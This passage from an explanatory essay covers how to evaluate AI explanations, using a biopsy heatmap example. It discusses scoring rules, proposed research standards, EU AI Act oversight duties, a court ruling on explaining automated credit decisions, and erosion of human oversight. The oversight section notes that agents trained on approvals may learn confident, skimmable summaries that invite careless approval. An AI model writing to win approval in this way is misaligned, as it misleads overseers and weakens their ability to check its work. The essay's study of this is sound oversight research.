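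When participants have the information they need, a researcher can begin to ask where their decisions went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss:

| Source of loss | Example in the biopsy trial |
|---|---|
| Prior | The physician assumes that cancer is as rare as in her own clinic |
| Receiver | She overlooks the shadow or misreads the heatmap's colours |
| Updating | She sees the shadow but raises her estimate of the risk too little |
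| Optimization | She estimates the risk correctly but chooses the wrong action for it |

A clearer heatmap might help a physician who overlooked a shadow on a scan, but not one who misjudged when a biopsy is worthwhile, so the two errors call for different remedies.

Researchers should pay participants according to the same scoring rule they use to judge them. If physicians earn a fixed sum for every correct answer, they have no reason to order the extra biopsies that a heavy penalty for missed cancers would justify. Hullman and colleagues also recommend scoring a decision against the best choice given the available information, not against the actual outcome.

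Researchers learn more by asking physicians for a probability as well as a decision, as long as the scoring rule rewards honest reports. One suitable rule is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where cancer counts as 1 and no cancer as 0. A physician who believes the risk is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 30%, but 0.30 if she reports zero. The researcher can use her reported probability to work out what she should have chosen at any decision threshold.

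Some researchers deliberately leave information out of their studies because people at work have to rely on experience and intuition. In a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman replies that this does not make a study more realistic, because people bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to their jobs. Their guesses about the missing details may not resemble what they would think at work.

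Studies that fail the test can still be useful. If physicians with heatmaps make better decisions than physicians without them, random assignment makes the heatmap the likely cause, even if everyone misjudged how common cancer was. But the researcher cannot conclude that either group was biased, or determine how close either came to the best possible performance.

### Proposals for common standards

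Sokol and Vogt want researchers to test the parts of an explanation separately. Researchers would use calculations to check whether an algorithm describes the model correctly, and experiments with people to check whether a display communicates well. Designers could then combine tested parts from a shared library and test the finished system as a whole. Sokol and Vogt suggest, for example, that a new algorithm for counterfactual explanations would need only technical checks, because people have already tested that type of explanation thoroughly.

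Testing the parts separately can reveal a faulty algorithm or a confusing display, but the hospital still needs to test them together on its own decision. Haag's meta-analysis found no average benefit from counterfactual explanations. Colin and colleagues found that people learned a lot about one classifier from a type of heatmap, but nothing about another classifier from the same type. Sokol and Vogt themselves warn that results from one setting often fail to carry over to another.

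The Dagstuhl seminar aimed to produce experimental designs that other researchers could reuse. Timo Speith's talk there illustrates the need, since he had found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explanations in 160 publications. Stumpf and colleagues recommend choosing measures to suit the purpose. Someone auditing a model needs explanations that are faithful and cover many cases, while a nurse deciding whom to admit needs to make good decisions and rely on the AI appropriately.

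In the seminar's sample experiment, nurses choose which patient should get the one free bed in intensive care. They choose alone, see the AI's ranking, and choose again. One group sees only the ranking, and two other groups each see the ranking with a different kind of explanation. This design measures what each explanation adds to the advice, but no group sees a meaningless explanation for comparison.

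For another sample experiment, the seminar participants were unsure whether to report the AI's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, a false figure would spoil the study. The AI would be wrong on 3 of 20 images, making it 85% accurate, and someone who believed it was right 95% of the time would have good reason to check it less.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on understanding models should lead people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken. These include overriding a model's advice, but also removing bad training data or repairing the model. The researchers judge work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps. A paper that says only that its findings "could inform safety research" does poorly on both. At a 2025 workshop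 on this subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They cite a benchmark in which instructing or retraining a language model often changed its behaviour more effectively than methods based on its internal workings. A hospital could likewise compare the heatmap with a second physician's opinion, if both cost about the same. Orgad and colleagues accept that curiosity-driven research has value and do not expect every study to lead to immediate action.

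These proposals lead to different conclusions about a heatmap that raised physicians' accuracy from 70% to 75% but did no better than random values on fidelity tests. Stumpf and colleagues would not have shown it to physicians, because they require technical checks first. Sokol and Vogt would discard the algorithm but might keep the display. Orgad and colleagues would count the better decisions in the heatmap's favour and ask whether something simpler worked as well. Hullman and colleagues' criteria do not cover fidelity.

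The hospital would have good reason to be cautious about such a heatmap. If the heatmap does not reflect what the model computes, the gain probably comes from persuasion, and would turn into a loss if the model became less accurate.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Article 26 also mandates human oversight (Langer, 2026). Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

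An amendment in July 2026 postponed some of these duties. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text, these dates now apply:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, under the Act's general starting date | 2 August 2026 |

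The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of regulated products, so a model that recommends biopsies would normally fall under the 2028 date. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it would not normally give the patient a right to an explanation of the biopsy recommendation. It is also unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

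No interpretability score can currently establish that a system complies with Articles 13 and 14. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the late arrival of these standards among the reasons compliance had become harder than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

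A company could still include a score in its evidence. A fidelity score might support a claim that the heatmap describes the model, but it doesn't show whether physicians interpret the heatmap correctly or resist wrong advice. A trial that counts how often physicians follow wrong advice is much closer to the concern of Article 14, although the Act does not explicitly require one. If a future standard set a minimum score, a system that met it could gain the legal presumption without anyone having shown that its explanations help people.

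European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on this right. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the assessor used and how, so that they can challenge the decision. It added that it might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

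The Court also ruled that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Fidelity alone therefore cannot satisfy this standard, since the algorithm is a perfectly faithful description of itself. A simple explanation that misdescribes the assessment would also fail, because the person has to learn about the procedure the assessor actually applied.

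A lender could test its explanations by showing them to people like its applicants and asking which data mattered, what change would have altered the result, and whether the record contains an error. The ruling does not require such a test, but the answers would be better evidence that people can understand the explanations than a satisfaction rating.

If an assessor believes that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

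### The objection that trials are slow and costly

A trial with hundreds of physicians may take a year or more, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Sokol and Vogt point out that user studies are expensive and hard to repeat with a changed design, whereas a researcher can compute another formal measure at any time.

Screening techniques with formal scores can reduce the number of physicians a trial needs. Suppose the hospital has 12 techniques for making heatmaps. Testing them all, along with the recommendation alone and a meaningless heatmap, would take 14 groups of 180, or 2,520 physicians. The researcher could first drop any technique that does no better than random values on several fidelity measures. Next, following Chen, Johnson and colleagues, she could train an agent on the heatmaps to see which contain useful information, and then try the few that remain on a dozen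 physicians. If one technique is left, the full trial needs three groups, or 540 physicians.

Colin and colleagues' experiment suggests that picking only the technique with the highest fidelity score could discard the best heatmap. Replacing the physicians with language models would be faster still, but Sokol and Vogt doubt the results would be meaningful, because each setting in which people use explanations is different.

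When a new version of the model comes out, the researcher can keep the cases, the software and the measurements of physicians working alone. She can rerun the calculations in a day and check whether the new model makes the same kinds of error. If it does, the old result is still a reasonable guide, but she needs new evidence from physicians if the model is much more accurate or fails on different patients.

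Whether a trial is worth its cost also depends on the stakes. It may not be worthwhile for a tool that sorts holiday photographs, but it is easier to justify for a heatmap that physicians will see with every mammogram, because even a small rise in overreliance could affect many patients.

### When overseeing an AI makes people worse at it

A one-session trial measures people while they are fresh and still have all their skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended work with AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

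Agents keep asking for permission to continue, and people tire of the requests and approve them without looking closely. People also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval more likely.

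Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records are necessary but not sufficient, because people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and long use of agents wears down both. No display can make up for an exhausting shift or for assigning the work to someone who doesn't understand it. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having an agent's work approved by someone who doesn't benefit from approving it.

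Their case is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. It includes studies of older kinds of automation, people's reports of their own fatigue, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with software developers. An experiment that followed people for months as they supervised agents would be a much better test.

An organisation can test whether reviewers become worse at catching an agent's mistakes by occasionally planting a known error in its output and checking whether the reviewer catches it. If 20 reviewers each receive one planted error a week, they provide 260 results every three months. If those results are independent, they are enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 70% to about 58% between one quarter and the next. Randomly giving half of the reviewers a new kind of explanation would also show whether it slows any decline.

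The organisation has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, which is harder in a clinic than in a software company. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees. Reviewers who know that their jobs depend on catching planted errors may become good at spotting them without getting better at finding the agent's own errors.
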